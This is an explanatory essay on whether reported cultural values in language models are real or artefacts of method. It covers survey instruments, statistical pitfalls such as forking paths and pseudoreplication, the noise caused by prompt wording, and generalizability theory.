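# Are reported cultural differences in language models real or artefacts of method?

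## What do studies mean when they say a model has a culture's values?

In artificial intelligence research, cultural alignment is how closely a language model's answers match those of people from a given culture. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were trained on enormous collections of human writing, much of it in English, and then on people's ratings of their replies. Since about 2023, researchers have given these models questionnaires on values and compared the answers with national surveys. Some studies report that models answer like Americans or Western Europeans. Others report that Chinese and American models differ, or that a model's values change with the language of the question.

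Critics suspect that the method produces some of these findings. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ask whether cultural alignment is a property of the models or an artefact of how researchers test them.

### The borrowed questionnaires

Most studies take their questions from one of three sources. The best known is the World Values Survey, which has recorded the views of over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, by the Policy Institute at King's. The survey's seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, so researchers who test a new model against it are comparing the model with people who answered several years earlier.

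The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map with two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular values reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression reflects how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. The axes use only some of the survey's questions, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*, so a model's place on the map depends on rather few answers.

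The Values Survey Module is the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who began with questionnaires that IBM employees filled in between 1967 and 1972. The current version, from 2013, has 24 questions on values, four for each of six dimensions:

- individualism: people look after themselves and their immediate families only
- power distance: the less powerful accept that power is unequal
- masculinity: society prizes achievement and assertiveness
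- uncertainty avoidance: ambiguity makes people uncomfortable
- long-term orientation: society encourages thrift and education as preparation for the future
- indulgence: people freely gratify their desires

The scoring matters for what follows. For individualism, respondents rate four features of an ideal job from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little importance). Writing m for a country's mean answer, the score is

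35 × (m_security − m_free time) + 35 × (m_family's respect − m_interesting work) + C

where C is a constant that the researcher sets. A country scores high if its people care more about free time and interesting work than about job security and what their families think. Averages over several hundred people rarely jump by a whole point. A single model that switches from 2 to 3 on one question moves its individualism score by 35 points.

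GlobalOpinionQA is the only one of the three made for studying language models. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions and the answers people gave in each country. Of these questions, 2,203 came from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

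### From a question to a verdict

In an invented example of the usual procedure, a researcher takes the statement "Children should obey their parents even when the parents are wrong", with five answers from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). She sends the model a text, called a prompt, that contains the statement, the answers and an instruction to reply with a number.

She sends it five times each to Model A and Model B, because the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. How much the answers vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. A short script extracts the number from each reply and discards replies without one, since a model may answer, for example, that it has no parents. She averages each model's numbers, rescales the averages so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, and compares them with the averages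 for Country X (0.75) and Country Y (0.40).

| | Answers in five runs | Mean | Rescaled | Distance from X | Distance from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3.4 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Her paper reports that both models lean towards X, A more strongly. If she lists the options in reverse order, B's mean might drop to 3.0. Its rescaled score would then be 0.50, which is 0.25 from X and 0.10 from Y, so she would report that B leans towards Y even though the model hasn't changed.

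Published studies follow much the same steps on a larger scale. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411. They set the temperature to zero, averaged three runs, rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with data from 15 countries.

Averages are not the only way to compare. Durmus and colleagues look at the whole spread of answers. For each question they take the probability that the model gives to each option and the share of a country's respondents who chose it. The similarity on that question is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, and a country's score is the average over all n questions:

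S(model, country) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − JS(P_model, P_country)]

The Jensen-Shannon distance compares two distributions by measuring how far each lies from their average. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Whether a model appears to match a country can depend on how the study measures similarity. If half the people in a country answer 1, half answer 5, and a model always answers 3, comparing the averages gives a perfect match because both are 3, but measuring the overlap between the distributions gives zero because nobody in the country answered 3.

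### Four claims under one phrase

A paper that says a model has a culture's values may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

**The model's answers are near those of certain countries.** In these studies, the model answers without being told who it is. Durmus and colleagues found that the Anthropic model they tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Tao and colleagues made a similar claim about GPT models on the cultural map. Such a claim needs human data from many countries and questions on more than one topic. One country is always the nearest, even when the model's answers are far from those of every country. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the Anthropic model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of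 Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model was closest to the Americans on this question, but still differed from them by about 40 percentage points.

The claim that **two models differ** needs no human data, but the models' answers must differ from each other more than one model's answers vary across runs and wordings. The claim holds only for the versions the researchers tested.

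**One model differs across prompt languages.** To support this claim, researchers have to check the translations and compare the differences with those produced by rewording the questions in a single language, because any change of wording might change the answers. Even a real shift may not be in the expected direction. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians.

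**A model told to play a group answers as that group does.** This instruction is called a persona prompt, and it might ask the model to answer as someone from Russia would. In the same study, such prompts made the model's answers across the whole set of questions most similar to those of the country named, but answers to individual questions could be badly wrong. The model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time without a persona and 73.9% of the time when answering as a Russian. The true figure for Russians was about 31%, so the persona moved the model further from real Russians on that question.

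One of these claims can hold while another fails. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models scenarios built on the two axes of the cultural map and varied the role, topic, language and temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, yet the models kept roughly the same order. On that evidence, it may be safe to say that model A is more secular than model B, but not that A is as secular as France.

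### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and validity, and *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies both standards to language models. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements give the same answer, and validity is how well the test measures what its users say it measures.

A test can be reliable without being valid. A program that prints "3" in reply to every question in Hofstede's module would be perfectly reliable. Both brackets in the individualism formula would equal zero, leaving a score of C, and the formulas for power distance and indulgence would cancel in the same way. The program would have a position on these dimensions and a nearest country in the tables, even though nothing about it is cultural. A real model that always prefers the middle option, or the first one, would get a "culture" in the same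 way, and running the test a thousand times would give the same result.

Researchers have rarely checked even reliability. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring models' values and found reliability statistics for three. Validity is harder to establish. The *International Questionnaire (VSM 2013)* includes questions about how often respondents feel nervous, how healthy they are and how proud they are to be citizens of their country. It is unclear what a model's answer to any of these would describe. Durmus and colleagues concede that the surveys have limited validity for models because nobody designed them for that purpose.

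One test of validity is whether a model's answers predict anything else it does. Didenko and colleagues collect discouraging results from earlier work. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between the values that models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task. In another benchmark, STONIC, the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04. People's stated values do not predict their actions very well either, so a correlation a little under 0.3 would not by itself show that the answers are invalid, but a correlation of 0.04 is hard to explain in this way.

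### The surveys are in dispute among humans too

It would be easier to judge the models if the human yardsticks were beyond doubt. They are not.

*Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) tested three of Hofstede's scales on 22,863 people, most of them students, in 57 countries. It used Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when answers to a scale's questions rise and fall together, with 0.70 conventionally considered acceptable. Across countries, alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance, where the negative sign means that answers to the questions tended to move in opposite directions. The new country scores also correlated only weakly with the published ones, at 0.17 to 0.28. Unusual samples do not seem to explain these results, since the same people's answers reproduced the World Values Survey's country differences on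 autonomy fairly well (a correlation of 0.65).

Hofstede had answered similar criticism of an earlier version by saying that the country scores were known to be valid, so the scales must be reliable. That reply is weak because the validity of the new scores is in question. He gives a better one in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), where he says that scores are comparable only between matched samples, meaning people who are alike in everything measurable except nationality. New groups should reproduce the differences between countries, but not necessarily the published scores. If he is right, studies should not compare a model's score with the published score for Japan, because a model matches no sample of IBM employees.

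The argument over the World Values Survey is about measurement invariance, the requirement that a set of questions measure the same thing in the same way in every country. Without it, a gap between two countries may reflect differences in how people understand the questions as well as differences in values. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested a twelve-question index that grew out of the self-expression axis and found that it failed the weakest form of the requirement across ten cultural zones. Only the three questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality passed stricter tests, and only under a more lenient statistical method. Sokolov also cites Alemán and Woods, who tested the map's two axes in 2016 and found them mostly not comparable outside a few Western post-industrial societies.

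Welzel and Inglehart think this standard is the wrong one. They argue that the index describes societies, so its parts need not correlate among individuals as long as country averages predict what the theory says they should, such as democracy. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, add that much of the failure is arithmetic. If nearly everyone in a country picks the end of a scale, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly, however well people understood the questions. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that statistical models for ordered answers can handle this. They also point out that checking country averages against outside facts already assumes that the averages are comparable. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not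 a prerequisite*, nonetheless side with Welzel and Inglehart in holding that comparisons can be valid without strict invariance.

Sociologists have not settled this, but even the lenient side's argument gives little support to tests of models. Welzel and Inglehart relax the internal standard because their country averages correlate with many other facts about countries. Models' questionnaire answers have no such record so far, and they are only weakly linked to the models' behaviour.

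Psychology had a related problem in its replication crisis of the 2010s. Researchers repeated many published experiments, often failed to get the original result, and put much of the blame on the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. Researchers who test language models have the same freedom and can use it easily, because a new prompt takes only minutes to try, so they are now adopting preregistration and multiverse analysis from psychology. Preregistration means fixing the hypotheses and the analysis in a dated public record before seeing the data. Multiverse analysis means running every defensible version of a study and reporting them all.

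## Why can a difference be statistically significant and still be an artefact?

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. A researcher who keeps testing for differences that don't exist should therefore get a false positive 5% of the time. This holds only if she chooses the test before seeing the data and the test correctly accounts for what varies by chance. Studies of models' values can easily violate both conditions.

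### Many tries at one result

Suppose there is no real difference and she runs ten independent tests. Each has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

With twenty tests it is 64%.

Ten analyses of the same answers tend to give correlated results. If the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, ten analyses produce at least one false positive about 29% of the time. At a correlation of 0.9, the rate is about 13%. It falls to 5% only at a correlation of 1, when all ten analyses are the same test.

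In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the choices that let researchers try more than one analysis "researcher degrees of freedom". For each scenario, they simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

| What the researcher may do | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
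| Pick either of two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5) or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one of them, or none | 12.6% |
| Pick the measure and add observations | 14.4% |
| Pick the measure, add observations and use gender | 30.9% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

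They also ran a real experiment in which listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles appeared to make students nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The short report mentioned 20 students, two songs and a statistical control for their fathers' ages. The full report added a third song, fourteen more students and about ten other measures, and disclosed that the team had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the control for father's age, p was 0.33.

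Simmons and colleagues reject a stricter significance threshold as a remedy because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding.

A study of models involves at least as many choices: the questionnaire, the prompt language, the temperature, how to treat refusals, which countries to compare and how to measure distance. Some evidence of how much such choices can matter comes from research that uses models to label texts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which 31% of the hypotheses tested led to wrong conclusions as the model and prompt varied. Someone who chose the settings deliberately could reverse the direction of 68% of the significant effects.

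### One analysis can mislead too

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value can be too small even when the researcher truthfully reports running only one analysis. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the choices in the analysis. The p-value is valid if the researcher fixes φ beforehand. But if she would have chosen differently with different data, she has computed T(y; φ(y)), and the p-value is too small.

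Suppose a researcher expects a Chinese model to be less individualist than an American one. If the individualism scores differ, she reports that. If they differ only when the questions are in Chinese, she reports that the language brings out the culture. If only the questions about family differ, she writes about family values. Each choice would seem natural once she had seen the answers, and she would never feel that she was searching for a result. But her chance of a false positive is the chance that at least one of these patterns appears when there is no real difference.

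Gelman and Loken discuss two 2013 papers from the same psychology journal. Beall and Tracy reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink around ovulation, comparing days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Durante and colleagues studied voting and compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. In response to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. For example, a difference for pink alone would also have fitted the theory.

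A researcher could also answer that she reports whatever the data show, as a scientist should. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this, but she then has to give up the p-value, because it depends on what she would have done if the data had been different.

### When the respondent is a model

Gelman and Loken add that these choices would matter much less with large real differences, large samples and precise measurement. Studies of models seem to have large samples, since another thousand runs cost very little. Such large samples create two further problems.

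One reason is that, with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Suppose Model A's answers on a five-point scale average 3.42 in the long run and Model B's average 3.40, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical chance variation, is 0.5 × √(2/n) for n runs per model. At 100 runs it is 0.07, far larger than the difference of 0.02. At 10,000 runs it is 0.007, and p is about 0.005. In the previous section's invented example, reversing the order of the options moved a model's mean by 0.4, twenty times the difference between Models A and B.

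Asking a model the same question repeatedly also adds no new evidence about a culture. A survey that asked one Dutch woman 24 questions a hundred times each would have 2,400 answers but only one respondent. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for analysing a model's responses as though they came from independent participants.

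### What a hundred runs are worth

The loss can be calculated. Let σ² be the variance of a single answer, n the number of runs of each question, and r the correlation among runs of one question. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For n runs of one question there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

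Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + r(n − 1)]

For independent runs it would be σ²/n. The factor 1 + r(n − 1) is the design effect, which survey statisticians use when they interview people in clusters. With k independent questions, both variances shrink by a factor of k and the ratio stays the same, so kn answers carry as much information as

kn / [1 + r(n − 1)]

independent ones. As n grows, this effective sample size approaches k/r and stops.

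In a hypothetical study that asks 24 questions 100 times each, with a correlation of r = 0.9 between answers to the same question, the design effect is 1 + 0.9 × 99 = 90.1. The 2,400 answers therefore carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

| Runs per question | Answers collected | Effective sample size at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 120 | 26.1 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 26.6 |
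| 10,000 | 240,000 | 26.7 |

Suppose the model's rescaled answers lie 0.05 above a country's averages, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If all 2,400 answers are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.006 and the gap is eight standard errors. The correct standard error is 0.058, which makes the gap less than one standard error and no evidence of a difference. If the 24 questions are Hofstede's, with four for each dimension, each dimension has the equivalent of 4.4 independent answers.

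An r of 0.9 is not extreme. Didenko and colleagues ran each of their 225 scenarios 30 or 50 times at temperature zero and found a median r of 0.985 across twenty models. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but these carried only as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones. Treating the runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Two Russian models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, also gave identical answers to every scenario that both answered, so they were not separate evidence.

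The correlation r can be lower at higher temperatures. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems at a temperature of 0.3 and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. For the median model, unlimited repetition could have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%.

Even a low correlation between responses to the same prompt matters when each prompt is used many times. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, used the same 350 prompts across eight model variants and three sets of instructions. The correlation was only 0.171, but the 8,830 responses held about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

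Some findings hold after this correction. In *The Granularity Gap*, every main effect kept its direction. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of whether models mimic a user's ideology, asked a model up to 116 survey questions with each of 2,700 invented biographies. After a correction for the repeated questions and biographies, the large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

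Repeated runs are also more useful when two models answer the same questions and the researcher analyses the differences question by question. The effects of a question that both models share then cancel out, so randomness between runs makes up more of the remaining variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In an unpaired comparison of single runs, two typical models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing alone lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over runs lowered it to between 2 and 4. The r in the formula should therefore be the correlation of the quantity the researcher averages, which in a paired comparison is the difference between the models.

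### Treating wording as random error

A researcher can ask the right number of questions and still mistake an effect of wording for a difference in values. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied this problem in simulated market research, where a model answers in the role of many invented shoppers. Each shopper read a customer's message about buying sneakers or boots and said whether they would be interested too. Helm and Priebe wrote many versions of each message, including "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers".

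To measure false positives, one study split 50 wordings of the same sneaker message into two halves and compared the halves as if they were different products. Two standard tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, had false-positive rates above 80% at a nominal 5%. The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer one message and compares that count with what coin tosses would produce. But a wording that draws more yeses may draw them from most of the shoppers at once, and the test then counts fifty shoppers leaning the same way as fifty independent pieces of evidence. The false-positive rate rose as shoppers, wordings and runs were added.

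Helm and Priebe confirmed the explanation by simulation. They let ρ be the share of the variance due to wording that all shoppers have in common. When ρ was zero, the sign test worked properly. When ρ was above zero, the test gave too many false positives, and the number grew as ρ rose. In nine of the ten Mistral and Qwen models they examined, ρ was between 0.09 and 0.48. They could not estimate ρ for the tenth because it always answered yes.

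Their remedy is a permutation test that treats each wording as one piece of evidence. For each wording, the researcher averages the difference between the two messages over all shoppers and runs, then averages these results across wordings to get T. If there is no real difference, each wording's result could as easily have had the opposite sign, so she flips the signs at random many times and recalculates the average each time. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as T. In the simulations, this test kept to its nominal error rate at every value of ρ.

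The same procedure can compare the values of two models. Suppose Model A scores higher than Model B by 0.10, 0.06, −0.04, 0.08, −0.02 and 0.06 under six wordings, an average of 0.04. With 1,000 runs per wording and a standard deviation of 0.3, this average is seven standard errors from zero in a test that treats the runs as independent. But 12 of the 64 possible patterns of signs give an average at least as far from zero, so the permutation test gives p = 0.19.

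Five wordings give 32 possible patterns of flips. The observed pattern and its mirror image always count towards p, so p cannot fall below 2/32, or 6.25%, and a study needs at least six wordings to reach significance at the 5% level. Helm and Priebe draw the flips at random and report some significant results with five wordings, which a full count of the patterns would not allow. They advise adding wordings before adding runs. With 50 shoppers and Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, 20 wordings with 5 runs each detected a difference between sneakers and boots in 67% of samples, against 16% for 5 wordings with 20 runs each.

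The test depends on the wordings being equivalent, and the researcher has to judge whether they are, which gives her another degree of freedom. Helm and Priebe's sneaker wordings include "running shoes" and "stylish sneakers", which a shopper might reasonably treat differently. A deeper problem, raised in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), is that on questions of opinion a model may use the wording or the order of the options as a cue for how to respond. Some of the variation is then systematic, and a researcher who only averages over it will miss that. Passing the test also doesn't make a result more likely to hold for other models. For example, the 8-billion-parameter models from Mistral and Qwen had opposite preferences between sneakers and boots.

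### Runs, wordings and questions

How large the error should be depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. For k questions, each in w wordings with n runs, a simplified version of Messing's formula for the variance of the average score is

Var = σ²_question/k + σ²_wording/w + σ²_question×wording/(kw) + σ²_run/(kwn)

The third term is there because a change of wording may affect some questions more than others. More runs shrink only the last term.

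If the claim is only that new runs of the same prompts would give the same result, the standard error includes just the last term, the one for runs. If the claim should also hold for other wordings of the same questions, it includes the two wording terms as well. If the claim is about a value that other questions could also have measured, it includes all four terms. The table shows how this changes the standard error in an invented study with 24 questions and scores from 0 to 1. The standard deviations are 0.20 for questions, 0.05 for wordings, 0.10 for the combination of question and wording, and 0.07 for runs. Both designs in the table use 2,400 answers.

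| The claim should hold for | One wording, 100 runs | Ten wordings, 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same prompts | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| New wordings of the same questions | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| New questions about the same value | 0.068 | 0.044 |

A researcher who used only one wording could not work out the 0.054 from her own data, because she would have no other wording to compare it with. She would see only the 0.001. Collecting more data can make this worse. In Messing's simulations, when the standard error leaves out the wording and other design choices, nominal 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because they narrow around a figure that is off by a fixed amount.

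Researchers can choose whether to treat a benchmark's questions as a fixed set or as a sample. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all runs on their programming problems into one interval made it about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set and about half as wide as it should be for new problems.

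A researcher who reports a model's place on the cultural map can defend treating the questions as fixed, because they define the map, but she still has to account for their wording. If she concludes that the model is individualist, she is making a claim about questions she did not ask. Hofstede's module has only four questions on individualism. With the invented figures above, variation between questions alone then gives a standard error of 0.10, a tenth of the whole scale, and more runs or wordings will not reduce it.

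## How large is the noise compared with the differences between models?

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) measured how much models' positions on the cultural map vary between runs and between question wordings. They gave twelve models the ten survey questions that Tao and colleagues had used to place GPT models on the map. The questions cover topics including the importance of God in the respondent's life, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, pride in one's nationality, and which qualities children should learn at home.

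Three of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, run on their developers' servers. The other nine are open models, which anyone can download. They are small by current standards, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the variation between runs by asking each question ten times with the same prompt but a different random seed, the number that starts off a model's random choices. They measured the effect of wording by putting 30 different instructions before the unchanged question. The instructions used ten phrases to describe the respondent, such as "an average human being", "a typical person" or "a world citizen", each in a neutral, friendly and combative version. The combative versions told the model to be blunt.

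For each model m and question q, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(m, q) = [σ_run(m, q) + σ_wording(m, q)] / σ_models(q)

σ_run is the standard deviation of the model's answers across the ten seeds, σ_wording is the standard deviation across the 30 instructions, and σ_models is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. If the ratio (σ_run + σ_wording) / σ_models is above 1, one model's answer varies more than the models typically differ from each other. When the small open model Gemma2-2B rated abortion from 1 to 10, its answers had a standard deviation of 1.66 across seeds and 0.90 across instructions. The models' averages had a standard deviation of 1.46, so the ratio was (1.66 + 0.90) / 1.46, or about 1.8.

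Of the 120 model-question pairs, 117 had enough answers to calculate a ratio. The ratio was above 1 for 49 pairs (42%) and above 2 for 14. The median was 0.87.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
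| AceGPT-7B | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

GPT-4o was much noisier than its smaller version, although both answered the same prompts through the same service. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that GPT-4o hedges or rephrases its numbers and that their script misreads the result, but they have no direct evidence. The median ratio also varied by question: it was 0.00 for the qualities that children should learn, 0.42 for respect for authority, 1.18 for the country's main goals and 1.38 for abortion.

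Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. It moved Qwen2.5-3B by 0.11.

A model can have a low ratio and still change its answer often. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio on homosexuality was only 0.57, yet 25 of 29 rewordings produced a different answer from the one it gave to the first instruction. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale. The ratio was low because the twelve models differed from each other even more, with a standard deviation of 2.16.

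Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride, so neither has a position on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad rightly left out these model-question pairs, since a model that never answers has no measurable spread and would otherwise look perfectly reliable. Partial refusals are harder to handle. The highest ratio in the study, 5.56 for AceGPT-7B on abortion, is based on five usable answers across seeds and nine across instructions.

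Rewording a question to avoid refusals can itself change the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B often refused the survey's version of the question. When they returned to the survey's version, the median ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

### Does a ratio above 1 rule out a comparison?

The 42% depends partly on the formula, which adds the standard deviations from runs and from wording. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(σ²_run + σ²_wording), which is smaller than the sum. Nguyen and Ahmad knowingly chose the sum as a cautious upper bound. With the square root, Gemma2-2B's ratio on abortion falls from 1.8 to 1.3. Recalculating every pair this way from their rounded figures leaves about 37 of the 117 ratios above 1, or roughly a third.

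The inputs also have problems. The GPT models answered the 30 instructions at their default temperatures, so their spread across wordings already includes some variation between runs, which the formula adds again. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nguyen and Ahmad recorded zero variation between runs on every question because its developer, Anthropic, offers no way to set the seed. They treat its ratios as lower bounds. Software between the researcher and the model can also produce a zero. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language models to grade the same texts repeatedly, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of an earlier reply.

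A more serious objection is that the ratio counts every effect of wording as noise, even one that moves all the models equally. Suppose three models answer 2, 3 and 4 after a neutral instruction, and 4, 5 and 6 after a friendly one. Each model's two answers have a standard deviation of 1.41, while the models' averages (3, 4 and 5) have a standard deviation of 1. Every ratio is therefore 1.41, although the gaps between the models are the same under both instructions.

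Some of the movement on the real map was shared across models. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models towards the secular and self-expressive corner, and the combative tone raised them by 0.51 units on the secular axis. Such a shift could change the answer to whether a model is as secular as France, but the part that two models share doesn't affect a comparison between them under the same instructions.

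The denominator, the spread between models, depends on which models are included. Adding one model with very different answers would widen the spread and lower the other models' ratios. If all twelve models gave nearly the same answer, the spread would be tiny and the ratios high, even though the agreement might be the most interesting result. So the high ratios do not contradict the same study's finding that every model it could place landed in the self-expressive half of the map.

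A wide spread between models also need not be cultural. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that contains pairs of opposites, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas a respondent who tends to pick high numbers agrees with both.

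They averaged each respondent's answers to the two kinds of statement and correlated the averages across respondents. Among 20,993 people, the correlation for the five traits lay between −0.69 and −0.82, as it should if people respond to the content. Among the models it was positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. If traits and a liking for one end of the scale are the only two sources of lasting differences, the liking accounts for a share of

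(1 + ρ) / 2

where ρ is the correlation. That comes to 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models. The tendency was weaker in proprietary models than in open ones, but still clear in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus.

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, so their percentages may not apply to questions about values, but the same mechanism could. On the map's ten-point questions, a model that tends to pick high numbers would rate homosexuality and abortion as justifiable and God as very important. Because this tendency is stable within a model, it would add to σ_models and be mistaken for signal.

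The 42% is also a limited guide to the systems most people use, because of the models tested. The median ratio was 1.05 for the nine small open models and 0.46 for the three larger ones. Results for newer models are mostly better, but they come from other tasks. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made decisions in medical cases. Rewording the patients' values more heavily barely increased the number of changed decisions (a correlation of 0.046), whereas reversing those values increased it sharply.

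Newer models vary in how consistently they answer, however. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models each answered two survey questions ten times on behalf of 340 people. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement between single runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or 0.98, but GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

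### How much does averaging help?

The ratio also describes a single administration, meaning one answer to one version of the prompt. Most researchers reduce the noise by averaging over several administrations. The size of the reduction depends on what they average over, and they can calculate it using generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing.

The theory splits the variance of scores into components. For a set of models that all answer under the same wordings, there are four:

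- σ²_model: lasting differences between models, whatever the wording
- σ²_wording: shifts that a wording causes in all models alike
- σ²_model×wording: shifts that a wording causes in some models more than in others
- σ²_run: variation between runs of the same prompt

To estimate them, a researcher has to give every wording to every model and run each combination at least twice. If she averages over w wordings with n runs of each, the generalizability coefficient is

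G = σ²_model / [σ²_model + σ²_model×wording/w + σ²_run/(wn)]

It is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between them. It is also roughly the correlation she should expect between these averages and those from a repeat of the whole study with new wordings and new runs. σ²_wording does not appear because a shift common to all models leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

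Suppose the model variance is 1.0, the model-by-wording variance is 1.5 and the run variance is 0.5.

| Design | Calculation | G |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.5 + 0.5) | 0.33 |
| One wording, ten runs | 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.5 + 0.05) | 0.39 |
| Ten wordings, one run each | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.15 + 0.05) | 0.83 |

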